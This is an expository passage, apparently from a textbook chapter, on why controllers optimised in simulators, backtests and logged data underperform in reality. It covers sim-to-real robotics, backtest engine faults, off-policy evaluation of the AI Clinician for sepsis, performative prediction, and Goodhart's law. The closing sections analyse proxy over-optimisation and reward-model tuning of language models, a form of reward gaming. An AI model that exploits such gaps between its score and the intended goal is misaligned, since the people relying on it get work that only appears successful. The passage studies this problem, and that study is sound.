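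The second simulator doesn't have to be more realistic than the first, because a controller that depends on a quirk of the first should score lower in any simulator without that quirk. A large fall in score is a warning, but a controller may pass because both simulators share an error, such as a floor with perfectly even grip. And if the designer revises the controller until it passes, the second simulator becomes part of the search, as a reused holdout does.

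### The same strategy in five backtest engines

Backtests contain errors of this kind too. A *backtest engine* is software that turns a strategy's orders into simulated profits, and several are free. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 fixed strategies through four public engines and one of their own. They used daily prices from 2020 to 2024 for 30 groups of six large American shares. For six of the strategies, the table gives the largest difference between any two engines, averaged over the 30 groups.

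| Strategy | Cost per trade | Largest difference in total return |
|---|---|---|
| Switch between two shares every day | 0 | 0 |
| Equal amounts of each share, adjusted monthly | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Two shares picked monthly by a random forest | 0.18% | 0.49% |
| 95% of the money in one share | 0.60% | 2.16% |
| Reshuffle the whole portfolio monthly | 0.18% | 3.61% |
| The same reshuffle at double the cost | 0.36% | 3.71% |

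For 12 of the 15 strategies, the difference between engines was below half a per cent, and no strategy had a positive Sharpe ratio in one engine and a negative one in another. The largest difference was 3.71 per cent, which the paper equates with about $37 million a year on a $1 billion portfolio. That annual figure is too high, because the 3.71 per cent is a difference in total return over five years.

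Yin and colleagues attribute all the differences between the five engines' results to how the engines charge trading costs, because the results were identical when trading was free. But they ran only the daily switch without costs, not the monthly reshuffle, and doubling the reshuffle's costs barely changed the difference between engines. The engines may also differ in something else that matters when a strategy replaces its whole portfolio, such as how they handle cash between sales and purchases.

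The researchers found much larger errors while setting up the engines. By default, the Backtrader engine divides the commission rate by 100, so a user who enters 0.18 per cent is charged 0.0018 per cent. It also rejected some purchases because it had not yet processed the sales that would pay for them. Before they fixed these faults, Backtrader's result for the daily switch differed from the other engines' results by 97 per cent. Another engine, NautilusTrader, stopped without an error message after 62 of the 1,258 trading days, and the researchers left it out of the comparison.

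These strategies were fixed in advance, so the study measures the size of the errors but not how far a search would exploit them. A strategy that sells and replaces everything each month makes 24 full-sized trades a year, which cost about 4.3 per cent of the portfolio at 0.18 per cent each. The commission fault reduces that simulated cost to about 0.04 per cent. A search run with the fault would favour rapid trading, and the strategy it chose would lose the uncounted 4.3 per cent a year in live use.

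Running the winner through a second engine would expose this fault, just as pseudo-reality exposes a quirk of one robot simulator, but not an assumption that the engines share. In this study, all five engines let the strategy trade at the closing price and charged a fixed percentage regardless of order size, so their agreement is not evidence that a large fund could trade on those terms.

### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

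A designer can use a few real tests to judge which simulated results to believe. The *transferability approach*, which Koos, Mouret and Doncieux introduced in 2012, searches for a controller that does well in simulation and that the simulator models accurately. A *transferability function* uses a description of the controller or of its simulated behaviour to predict how closely its real behaviour will match the simulation.

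For the four-legged robot, the description consisted of the simulated distance, the average height of the robot's centre and its final heading. The search kept a population of 40 gaits and ran for 200 generations. Every 20 generations, it picked the gait that differed most from the rest and tried it on the real robot. It then used the gap between the simulated and real paths to update the predictions for similar gaits. At the end, the researchers took the gait with the best simulated score among those whose predicted transferability was above a set level.

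Mouret and colleagues argue that it is easier to use the real tests to predict when the simulation is unreliable than to predict the real distance directly. Predicting the distance, they say, amounts to learning a simulator from about ten observations, whereas an unreliable simulation often shows simple signs. In many simulators, for example, robots bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground. A rule that marks as unreliable any gait in which the robot's centre rises above a certain height would catch these cases without any model of the physics.

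The approach used about ten real tests per search, and its gaits covered nearly the same distance in reality as in simulation. They also went further on the real robot than gaits from any of the alternatives, which included running 20 tests directly on the robot, predicting the real distance, and using ordinary simulation followed by ten steps of adjustment on the robot. They did not reach the best possible distance, which was about 1,500 mm both in simulation and in reality. A search that avoids gaits the simulator models badly will also miss the good ones among them. The task was easy, with two settings and many good solutions, and ten tests would cover much less of a problem with thousands of settings.

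### A live trial of video-streaming controllers

Video streaming allows a much larger test than robot experiments, which usually involve a handful of machines. A streaming service cuts each video into pieces a few seconds long and stores every piece at several quality levels. A controller chooses the level for each piece. If the level is too high for the connection, the viewer's store of downloaded video (the *buffer*) runs out and the picture freezes. A level that is too low gives the viewer a worse picture than the connection allows.

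Researchers had long compared such controllers in simulators and *emulators*, which run real streaming software over an artificial network. Many of these tests replay recorded network speeds. This adds a further bias, because a recording cannot respond to the controller's choices. *Learning in situ* (2020) compared controllers on real viewers instead. Francis Yan and colleagues built Puffer, a free website that streams live American television, and randomly assigned a controller to each viewing session without telling the viewer which one. The study covered 38.6 years of viewing by 63,508 people.

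The simplest controller relies mainly on how much video is in the buffer and raises the quality as the buffer fills. More sophisticated rivals had beaten controllers of this kind in simulation or emulation, including Pensieve, a neural network trained by trial and error on simulated connections. On Puffer, none of the established rivals was clearly better overall. Pensieve's streams froze slightly less often than the simple controller's, but their picture quality was worse. Streams from a controller that planned ahead using predicted network speeds had about the same picture quality as the simple controller's and froze more.

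Pensieve's deficit in the trial had possible causes other than simulator error. Its training rewarded a high data rate, while the trial measured how closely the picture matched the original, so part of the deficit came from this difference in goals. Freezes are also rare and vary greatly between connections, so even years of viewing data leave small differences uncertain.

Fugu combines a conventional planning method with a neural network that predicts how long each piece of video will take to arrive. When the network was trained on data from Puffer, Fugu did better overall than the other controllers. When the same design was trained in an emulator, it did well there but much worse with real viewers. Because the design was the same, the difference points to the training environment. The version trained on Puffer data also had the advantage of learning from the same service and audience on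 which it was later tested.

### Whether a more accurate simulator solves the problem

A more detailed simulator does not always produce a better controller. Fixing a known fault, such as Backtrader's commission rate, is always worthwhile, and a perfect simulator would leave no errors to exploit, but designers have to choose between imperfect ones.

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking Sim2Real* on robots that had to find their way through unfamiliar buildings with a depth camera. In both of their simulators, a neural network commanded a speed and direction once a second. The detailed simulator calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The simple one had no leg physics and moved the robot to where the command would take it, unless something was in the way.

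The researchers trained three controllers of each kind and tested each one on five routes through an office lobby, using Spot, Boston Dynamics's four-legged robot. The controllers from the simple simulation reached the goal in all 15 attempts. Those from the detailed simulations succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts with one physics program and 67 per cent with another. The gap is large, although all the routes were in one lobby and 15 successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 82 per cent.

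Truong and colleagues give two reasons why controllers trained in a simple simulation can outperform those trained with detailed physics. The first is that the simple simulation runs faster. In one comparison, it gave the controller 500 million steps of practice instead of 50 million, in less than half the time. That controller scored 12 percentage points higher even when both were tested with the detailed physics. The second reason is that controllers can overfit to the detailed physics of one simulator. For a smaller robot, the success rate of controllers trained with detailed physics fell from 50 per cent in one simulation program to 22 per cent in another, although both use the same underlying physics engine.

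The result depends on Spot having its own software for moving its legs, which the researchers could not copy into a simulator. The detailed simulation therefore modelled a different walking system, and the simple one left out leg movement, which the real robot handles by itself. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a controller for the legs, or for a hand that handles objects, needs detailed physics.

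They also improved the simple simulator with a small amount of real data. They recorded 6,000 differences between the speeds they commanded and the speeds Spot reached, and added random errors of the same size during training. The controllers still reached the goal every time, and their routes were about 5 percentage points more efficient. *Simulate Less, Expect More* (2023) proposes using simple simulators for robot swarms and making the simulated robots less capable than the real ones. The remaining errors then mostly understate what the real robots can do, so a search has less to exploit.

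Aoshima and Servin compared simulators of a wheel loader, a vehicle that scoops up gravel, with measurements from three real loading operations. The error was about 10 per cent and depended only weakly on the level of detail, although some simulators ran five times faster than real time and the most detailed needed 10,000 seconds to simulate one second. A controller tuned in a fast simulator lost 5 per cent of its performance when run in a much more detailed one, although the two simulators differed by about 15 per cent. The controller was not tested on a real loader, so the 5 per cent loss is only a difference between simulators.

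In *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that when outcomes are partly random, a simulator that predicts more accurately does not necessarily produce controllers that perform better in real use. Accuracy averages over everything the simulator predicts, but only some of those predictions affect decisions.

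A controller that heats a greenhouse at night could be trained in either of two simulators. The first predicts the average overnight temperature exactly but ignores the variation from night to night, so its controller heats just enough for an average night, and the plants freeze on colder ones. The second always predicts three degrees too cold. Its predictions are worse, but its controller leaves a safety margin and may save the plants.

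Anand and colleagues therefore adjust the simulator to improve the controller's real results. An inner loop trains the controller in the simulator. An outer loop tries it in the real world and changes the simulator's parameters in the direction that should improve real performance. In a test with a small drone, they started the simulator with half the correct mass. The final mass was still wrong, but the controller was close to the best possible. The "real" drone was another copy of the simulator, as were the "real" systems in their other examples. The argument shows that a more accurate simulator isn't always more useful for training a controller, but not how often this happens in practice. The outer loop also uses its live trials to tune the simulator, and through it the controller, so a fair evaluation needs new trials.

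A designer could instead measure whether a simulator ranks controllers correctly. Aoshima and Servin describe a *sim-to-real correlation coefficient*, which compares the simulated and real performance of a set of controllers. A value near 1 means that a better simulated score reliably goes with better real performance. The coefficient would be 1 even if every controller scored 20 points lower in reality, so it does not measure the size of the shortfall. It also applies only to controllers like those in the set, so it does not predict what happens if a longer search finds a new flaw in the simulator.

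### Controllers that succeeded outside the simulator

Some controllers trained largely in simulation have done very well in reality. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced an autonomous drone called Swift against three human champions on an indoor course. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest lap. At racing speed, small errors in the modelled air flow, motors or camera estimates can make a drone crash into a gate.

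The team first trained Swift in an ordinary simulator, then flew it on the real course while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position. They used the recordings to model how the drone's movement differed from the simulated physics and how its position estimates differed from its true position. They added both error models to the simulator and trained the controller further. Because the controller itself flew the recorded flights, the corrections were most accurate for the manoeuvres it used. This narrow focus also limits the result, since Swift raced on a course it had trained for, in steady indoor conditions, and a crash usually ended its race.

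He, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *ASAP* to teach a humanoid robot athletic movements such as jumps and kicks. They trained controllers in simulation to imitate human motion, then ran them on the real robot and recorded its movements. When they replayed the same commands in the simulator, the simulated robot moved differently. They trained a second model to adjust the commands so that the simulated movements matched the recorded ones, and then trained the controllers further in the corrected simulator. On the real robot, the retrained controllers followed the intended movements more closely than the original controllers had. Collecting enough real data for all 23 joints was impractical, so the team corrected only the ankles in the real-robot experiments.

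Both teams ran a controller on the real machine, measured where the simulator was wrong about its behaviour, and retrained it. Retraining can produce new behaviours for which nobody has measured the simulator's errors, so the final version still needs a test on the real machine. This cycle is practical for robots because a team can repeat a flight or a jump many times in an afternoon. It is harder to measure how a market responds to a large order, because a trader cannot rerun the day without the order.

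## What recorded data cannot show about the world's response

A market log contains the prices that followed the orders traders placed, and a hospital's records contain what happened to patients after the treatments their doctors chose. Neither shows what would have happened if the traders or doctors had acted differently. But a new controller is only useful if it sometimes acts differently from the old one, so its designer has to estimate results that nobody observed.

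### Estimating a new controller's value from an old log

*Off-policy evaluation* uses the log of one controller to estimate how well another would do. Suppose a log contains N histories, each a series of situations *s* and actions *a* that ends in a result R. *Importance sampling* gives more weight to the histories that the new controller would have been more likely to produce:

V̂ = (1/N) Σₙ wₙRₙ, where wₙ = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ).

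Here π(a | s) is the probability that a controller takes action *a* in situation *s*, and Π multiplies the ratios for all the decisions in a history. If doctors give a drug to 30 per cent of patients and the new controller would give it to everyone, each treated patient counts 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 times and untreated patients are left out.

The estimate is right on average under two conditions. The old controller must have sometimes taken each action the new one would take, and the log must include everything that affected both the action and the result. If doctors withheld the drug from patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the treated patients were healthier to begin with, so the estimate overstates how much the drug improved survival.

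Even when both conditions hold, a long series of decisions can leave too few recorded histories that match what the new controller would do. Suppose the log has 10,000 histories, and at each decision the old controller chose the less common of two actions 30 per cent of the time. If the new controller would always choose that action, only about 30 per cent of the remaining histories still match after each decision.

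| Decisions per history | Expected number of histories that match the new controller | Weight of each match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 270 | 37 |
| 5 | 24 | 412 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 169,351 |

With ten decisions, there is a 94 per cent chance that no history matches, which makes the estimate zero. If exactly one matches and that patient survived, the estimated survival rate is 169,351 / 10,000, or about 1,700 per cent. These estimates average out to the right answer over many logs, but the designer has only one. She can divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which is called *weighted* importance sampling. The estimate then stays between 0 and 100 per cent, but it is biased, and if only one patient matches, it is either 0 or 100 per cent, depending on whether that patient survived.

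A new controller wastes less data if its choices are closer to the old one's. If the new controller chose the less common action half the time instead of always, the 10,000 weighted histories would be about as informative as 1,750 equally weighted ones.

A search tends to favour the controllers with the least evidence, because their estimates vary most. Suppose 100 controllers all have a true survival rate of 80 per cent. Fifty make choices similar to the doctors', so each has 400 recorded patients whose treatment matches its choices. The other fifty make unusual choices, and each has only ten matching patients. If the estimates are independent, the best of the first fifty will score about 85 per cent. At least one of the other fifty will almost certainly score 100 per cent, with ten survivors out of ten, and the search will then pick an unusual controller.

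### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that recommends doses of both. Every four hours, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and chooses one of 25 dose combinations.

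The researchers built 500 versions of the AI Clinician from the records of one American hospital. They evaluated each with weighted importance sampling and kept the version with the highest lower confidence limit, a rule meant to penalise uncertain estimates. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 (every patient dies) to +100 (every patient survives), the doctors' treatment had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's had 84.5. A value of 84.5 implies that at most 8 per cent of patients would die, about half the 16.4 per cent who died in hospital. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98 per cent of the time. But no patient had been treated on its advice, and the comparison was based on estimates from the records.

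A holdout scored by the same method, such as the second set of hospitals, can show whether the version chosen from the 500 scored well by luck, but it cannot reveal errors in the method.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues had already tested such methods on a similar controller, built from the same hospital's records, in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatment the controller recommended throughout their stay. With 25 patients, an estimated survival rate of 80 per cent has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Even a controller that always made the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. The 25 matching patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients.

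One version of importance sampling ranked a policy of never giving either drug above all the others tested. To score that policy, the method counts only patients who received neither drug, and doctors withhold both drugs mainly from patients who are less ill.

Gottesman and colleagues also found that learned controllers tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The data contained almost no untreated patients, so the algorithm had many recorded deaths after treatment but no evidence that withholding it was harmful.

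The second piece of evidence for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it recommended. Gottesman and colleagues plotted this relationship for their own controller and saw the same pattern, but they also saw it for policies of random doses and no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so matching a small recommended dose will appear to improve survival even if the recommendation is useless.

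Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out a similar warning sign in the original paper's results, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 models. They argued that the evaluation counts deaths against the doctors but ignores them for the AI Clinician whenever it would have acted differently, so the AI Clinician's score leaves out the hard cases. Their reconstruction of the controller recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

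They also objected to summarizing the data in four-hour periods. A patient's blood pressure can fall, a doctor can give a vasopressor and the pressure can recover, all within one period. The summary may show normal pressure alongside a dose of the drug, and the controller could learn from this to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. A later simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found that controllers trained on fixed periods perform badly when the time between decisions varies. Retrospective tests on data divided in the same way cannot detect this problem.

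Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the reconstruction revealed little about their system because it used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. That is a fair objection to the example of the untreated patient. They also noted that the AI Clinician recommends vasopressors more often than doctors give them, so it had not simply learned to withhold treatment.

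Other parts of the reply are less convincing. As evidence that the system avoids rare choices, Komorowski and colleagues reported that more than 5 per cent of doctors had taken the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. But the evaluation depends on patients whose treatment matched the recommendations at every step. Even if doctors took the recommended action half the time, independently at each step, only about one patient in 8,000 would match for 13 steps. They also showed that their model of patients predicted a death rate of 22.47 per cent under the doctors' treatment, almost exactly the actual 22.5 per cent. A model could pass that test and still be wrong about treatments that doctors rarely gave. Komorowski and colleagues did agree that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

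Prospective testing has not settled the question. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for a passive evaluation, and Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a "shadow mode" in two British hospital trusts, where the doctors on duty do not see the recommendations. Such a test can show whether the software works with live records, but not what would happen to a patient who received the recommended dose. In a second study, doctors were to see the recommendations. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of that study's registry entry, lists a planned enrolment of 64 participants, a planned finish in June 2023 and an unknown status. Neither study appears to have any published results.

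In the most recent study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system for the same kind of decision, though it may not be the same system. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations improved on the original treatment overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians six complex cases. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the advice. Old records cannot show this willingness to overrule bad advice. The experiment measured the physicians' choices but not patient outcomes.

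### When the action changes the data

A designer can also replay a log instead of reweighting it. Backtests and many streaming tests work this way. Replay can test any sequence of actions, but it assumes that those actions would not have changed the recorded data.

In video streaming, the download speed in a log can depend on how much video the old controller requested. A connection takes time to reach full speed, so a small piece of video may finish downloading while the connection is still speeding up. Suppose the old controller requested a small piece and the log records an average speed of 4 megabits per second. A new controller would have requested a piece of 16 megabits with three seconds of video left in the buffer. Replaying the log at the recorded speed gives a four-second download and a one-second freeze. But if the larger piece would have averaged 8 megabits per second, the download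 would have taken two seconds and the picture would not have frozen.

Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, separate the controller's effect on the speed from the underlying condition of the network. If *m* is the recorded speed, *a* the size requested and *u* the hidden condition, they assume that

m = F(a, u),

and that *a* does not affect *u*. The method first infers *u* from the recorded speed and size, then calculates the speed that a different size would have produced under the same *u*.

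Many combinations of F and *u* would fit the log equally well. To choose among them, the researchers used data from Puffer, the site that assigned streaming controllers to viewers at random. Because assignment was random, the hidden conditions should have the same distribution for every controller. One neural network infers the conditions, and another is trained to identify the controller from them. If the second network does better than chance, the inferred conditions still reflect the controller's choices. Training continues until it does no better than chance and the model also predicts the recorded results well.

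The data covered more than 230,000 sessions on slow connections and five controllers. Alomar and colleagues left out one controller at a time and predicted how much of the time its viewers would see a frozen picture. Their errors were 2 to 28 per cent, compared with 49 to 68 per cent for ordinary replay. A neural network trained to predict the next step without correcting for hidden conditions was more flexible but still biased, with errors of 29 to 187 per cent.

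They then used the method to tune a controller called BOLA1, whose video had frozen 82 per cent more than the simple buffer-based controller's. The search tried over 150 settings in two days. Ordinary replay predicted that video would still freeze 1.34 times as much with the chosen version as with the simple controller, but with real viewers it froze only 0.7 times as much. A designer who relied on replay would have rejected an improvement, so replay can underestimate a controller's performance as well as overestimate it.

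This live result is strong evidence for the correction, though the researchers deployed only one new version. CausalSim ranked two controllers with similar performance in the wrong order. It also needs logs collected by randomly assigning several controllers, and few logs are collected that way.

Trading has the same problem, because a large purchase pushes up the price the buyer pays. This is *price impact*. A common rule of thumb is

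price change ≈ σ × √(Q / V),

where σ is the share's daily volatility, Q the size of the order and V the day's trading volume. For a share with a volatility of 2 per cent, an order for 1 per cent of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.2 per cent, and an order for 9 per cent moves it by about 0.6 per cent. A strategy that expects to gain 0.3 per cent on each trade could make money at the smaller size and lose money at the larger one. A replay of recorded prices would give it the same percentage return at both.

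The log may also contain the effects of the fund's own earlier orders. If the fund's old controller bought a share every Monday, its purchases may have slightly raised Monday's prices. A search could then produce a strategy that profits in the backtest by buying on Friday and selling on Monday. That profit disappears when the fund retires the old controller, because the old controller's purchases were raising the price.

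### When other investors learn the rule

A strategy that is too small to move prices can still stop working once other people copy it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff studied 97 company characteristics that academic papers had found to predict share returns. For each characteristic, they measured the return from buying the shares it predicted would do well and betting against the rest.

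"Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" compared the returns of published stock-trading strategies over three periods: the original sample, the time between the end of that sample and publication, and the time after publication. Returns were 26 per cent lower in the second period and 58 per cent lower in the third than in the original sample. A strategy that had earned 10 per cent a year in the original sample would on average have earned 7.4 per cent from then until publication and 4.2 per cent afterwards.

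In the middle period the data are new but most investors have not read the paper, so the effect of luck in the original sample should have disappeared while copying has hardly begun. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 per cent fall in this period as an upper limit on statistical bias, because some traders may have learned of a result early. They attribute the further fall, 32 per cent of the original return, to investors who trade on the published research. Returns fell less where trading was riskier or more expensive, as one would expect if copying causes the decline.

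The split is an average over many predictors and can't be applied to a single strategy. Markets also change for other reasons, and the period after publication is always the latest of the three. But the papers appeared in different years, so a general change in the market would not coincide with every publication date.

### When a controller shapes its next tuning data

Many designers retune a controller on logs from its own live use. If people respond to the controller, each version changes the data that will select the next. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this *performative prediction*. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that arises when a controller with settings θ is in use, and let ℓ(z; θ) be its loss on an item *z*. Its live loss is

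E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Retuning looks for new settings θ that minimise the loss on fixed data from D(θₜ), the distribution produced under the current settings θₜ. A controller is *performatively stable* if retuning on the data it generates leaves it unchanged, but it may not be the best controller. For example, a bank might charge borrowers in one district a high interest rate because it expects them to default, and the high payments cause some of the defaults. The new data match the bank's forecast, and the bank has no records of loans at a lower rate that could show whether fewer borrowers would have defaulted.

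A toy model proposed in 2025 applies this idea to the controller that decides how much computing an AI system spends on each query. Queries are either easy or high-stakes, and the controller gives each one cheap or expensive computing. At first, 1 per cent are high-stakes. Hostile users notice when high-stakes queries get cheap computing and send more of them. If α is the high-stakes share and *p* the fraction of those queries that get cheap computing, the next round's share is

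α + β × α × p, up to a maximum of 1,

where β measures how strongly the hostile users respond.

The model doesn't specify the other quantities, so the figures here are invented. Let β be 1. With light computing, the system correctly answers 95 per cent of easy queries and 60 per cent of high-stakes ones. With heavy computing, it correctly answers 97 and 95 per cent. The score is the percentage of correct answers, minus 10 points if every query gets heavy computing and proportionally less if fewer do. The controller cannot tell the two kinds of query apart. It starts by giving light computing to a quarter of all queries, and each update moves another quarter to light computing if that would have raised the score on the latest log.

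| Round | Queries given cheap computing | High-stakes share | Score | High-stakes errors per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.0% | 88.9 | 138 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.3% | 90.8 | 281 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.9% | 92.5 | 586 |
| 4 | 100% | 3.3% | 93.9 | 1,313 |
| 5 | 100% | 6.6% | 92.7 | 2,625 |
| 6 | 100% | 13.1% | 90.4 | 5,250 |
| 7 | 100% | 26.3% | 85.8 | 10,500 |

Over the first four rounds, the score rises while high-stakes errors increase more than ninefold. All three updates look like improvements on the log because nearly all the queries they affect are easy. From round 4 on, the controller stays the same, and these errors keep doubling only because hostile users send more high-stakes queries.

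With these figures, the process eventually corrects itself. Expensive computing is worthwhile when more than about 24 per cent of queries are high-stakes, so the search would restore it using the log from round 7. If the log did not record high-stakes errors, for instance because users failed to notice them, the process would never correct itself. A controller that could recognise high-stakes queries would have given them expensive computing from the start.

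The toy model is a conceptual argument with no accompanying experiment. It shows that a score on logged data can rise while harm grows, but not how often real controllers behave this way or how quickly hostile users respond.

### Telling a response from drift

Conditions also change for reasons unrelated to the controller. Networks get faster, hospitals admit different patients and interest rates rise. This is called *drift*. In the BOLA1 trial, the simple buffer-based controller had not changed, but its average picture quality differed from that in the original data. Alomar and colleagues therefore compared the simple and tuned controllers within each period, rather than comparing predicted values directly with the new results. CausalSim had predicted that the simple controller would freeze 58 per cent more than the tuned one, and in the later trial it froze 43 per cent more.

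Running the old controller unchanged alongside the new one can help measure drift. Suppose the old controller's live score falls from 70 to 66 over six months, while the new one's falls from 75 to 65. If drift affects both equally, it explains 4 points of the new controller's 10-point fall. The other 6 may come from the world's response to the new controller, or the new controller may be more sensitive to the same drift.

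The timing and pattern of the remaining fall in performance can help identify its cause. An immediate effect such as price impact appears with the controller's first action, grows with the size of its actions and fades soon after it stops. A fund can test for price impact by randomly varying the size of its orders. Copying begins when other investors learn of the strategy, and it also lowers returns for others already using it. Copying should be weakest where trading is expensive, and it will continue even if the fund stops its own controller.

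Users react to a controller, and this feedback changes the mix of queries it receives. If the controller scores as well as before on a fixed set of old queries but worse on new ones, the queries have changed. Drift unrelated to the controller could also change the mix. Feedback is the more likely cause if the new queries concentrate where the current version is weak, and if that concentration moves after an update changes the weak points.

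Comparing a new controller with the old one fails when the new one's actions also affect the old one's results. If both trade the same stock, the new controller's orders change the prices the old one pays. The old controller's score then falls too, and the designer mistakes part of the market's response for drift.

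## When the score is not the thing wanted

Suppose a designer has unlimited clean data and a perfect simulator. Luck does not affect the score of the controller she picks, and the controller gets the same score in live use. She can still be disappointed, because the score may measure something other than what she wants. More data or a better simulator will not reduce this gap, P − U.

### A cleaning robot with the wrong score

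A hypothetical cleaning robot has ten hours a night, which its controller divides between scrubbing, sweeping and standing idle. In an hour, scrubbing covers 200 square metres and removes 300 grams of dirt, while sweeping covers 300 square metres and removes 200 grams. The designer wants the dirt removed, but area is easier to measure, so she tunes the controller to maximise the area covered.

Across ordinary controllers, the area a robot covers is a good guide to how much dirt it removes. If she divided the night at random, area and dirt removed would have a correlation of 0.79, mainly because a robot that works longer covers more area and removes more dirt. A search that starts with an idle robot and follows the slope of the score adds three hours of sweeping for every two of scrubbing, in proportion to the area each covers per hour.

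| Scrubbing (hours) | Sweeping (hours) | Idle (hours) | Area (m²) | Dirt removed (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 2,600 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 2,800 | 2,200 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

Once the idle time runs out, the search can raise the area covered only by replacing scrubbing with sweeping. Each hour switched adds 100 square metres but leaves another 100 grams of dirt on the floor. Among robots that work all night, area covered and dirt removed have a correlation of −1. The search ends with a controller that removes 2,000 grams, although it had earlier tried one that removed 2,400. A robot that only scrubbed would have removed 3,000.

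### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a general version of this argument for controllers that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. They describe a controller by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. These frequencies, written η, locate the controller as a point in space, and all the possible controllers together fill a solid with flat faces. The robot's possible nights form a simple two-dimensional case, a triangle. A controller's total reward is

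J = η · R,

which means multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action and adding up the results. A reward function R therefore corresponds to a direction in this space, the one in which total reward rises fastest. The angle θ between the directions of the true reward and the proxy measures how much they disagree. If it is zero, they rank all controllers identically.

Inside the solid, training moves roughly in the proxy's direction, and the true reward also rises as long as θ is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and run along it. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward starts to fall. Each further face turns the path again, so longer training gives the true reward more chances to fall. The robot's two directions are only 23 degrees apart, yet it starts collecting less dirt as soon as its search reaches the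 edge of the triangle.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy harder first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used small artificial problems, such as crossing a grid, and proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. They computed the controllers from a complete description of each problem, so sampling luck and simulator errors played no part. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That share depends on how they generated the problems and proxies, so it does not estimate how often real controllers are affected.

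Their remedy is to stop training when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × |R|,

where |R| is the length of the proxy's reward vector, counting only directions in which a controller can move. A slow gain means that the path is running almost at right angles to the proxy's direction, so a true reward within θ of the proxy could already be falling. The robot's search gains 361 square metres per unit of distance inside the triangle and 71 along the edge. With θ at 23 degrees, the threshold is about 139, and the search stops at 2,600 square metres, where it has removed the most dirt.

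This rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it also lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. It loses reward because it guards against every true reward within the angle, including ones that would have kept rising. If the robot's designer had really wanted area, she would have missed out on 400 square metres by stopping at 2,600. She also needs an upper limit for θ, and if she sets it too low, the rule may not protect her. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a more expensive evaluation, such as expert judgement.

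### Light and heavy tails

The robot's loss is limited because a night has only ten hours. In other problems a score can be wrong by any amount, and the harm depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose the goal follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score adds an independent error. If the error has the same distribution, a controller is worth half its score on average, as in the regressional model. If instead the probability density of large errors falls only as the fourth power of their size, a controller that scores 10 is worth about 0.4 on average, and one that scores 20 about 0.2, because almost all of such a high score is error.

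The second kind of error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selecting for ever higher scores. If the error is independent, its tail is light enough, and the goal has no upper limit, the average value of the goal rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average value of the goal ends up no higher than with no selection.

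They were interested in language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then tune the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. To keep it close to familiar behaviour, they subtract a penalty based on the *KL divergence*,

KL = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the probability of answer *x* after tuning and Q(x) its probability before.

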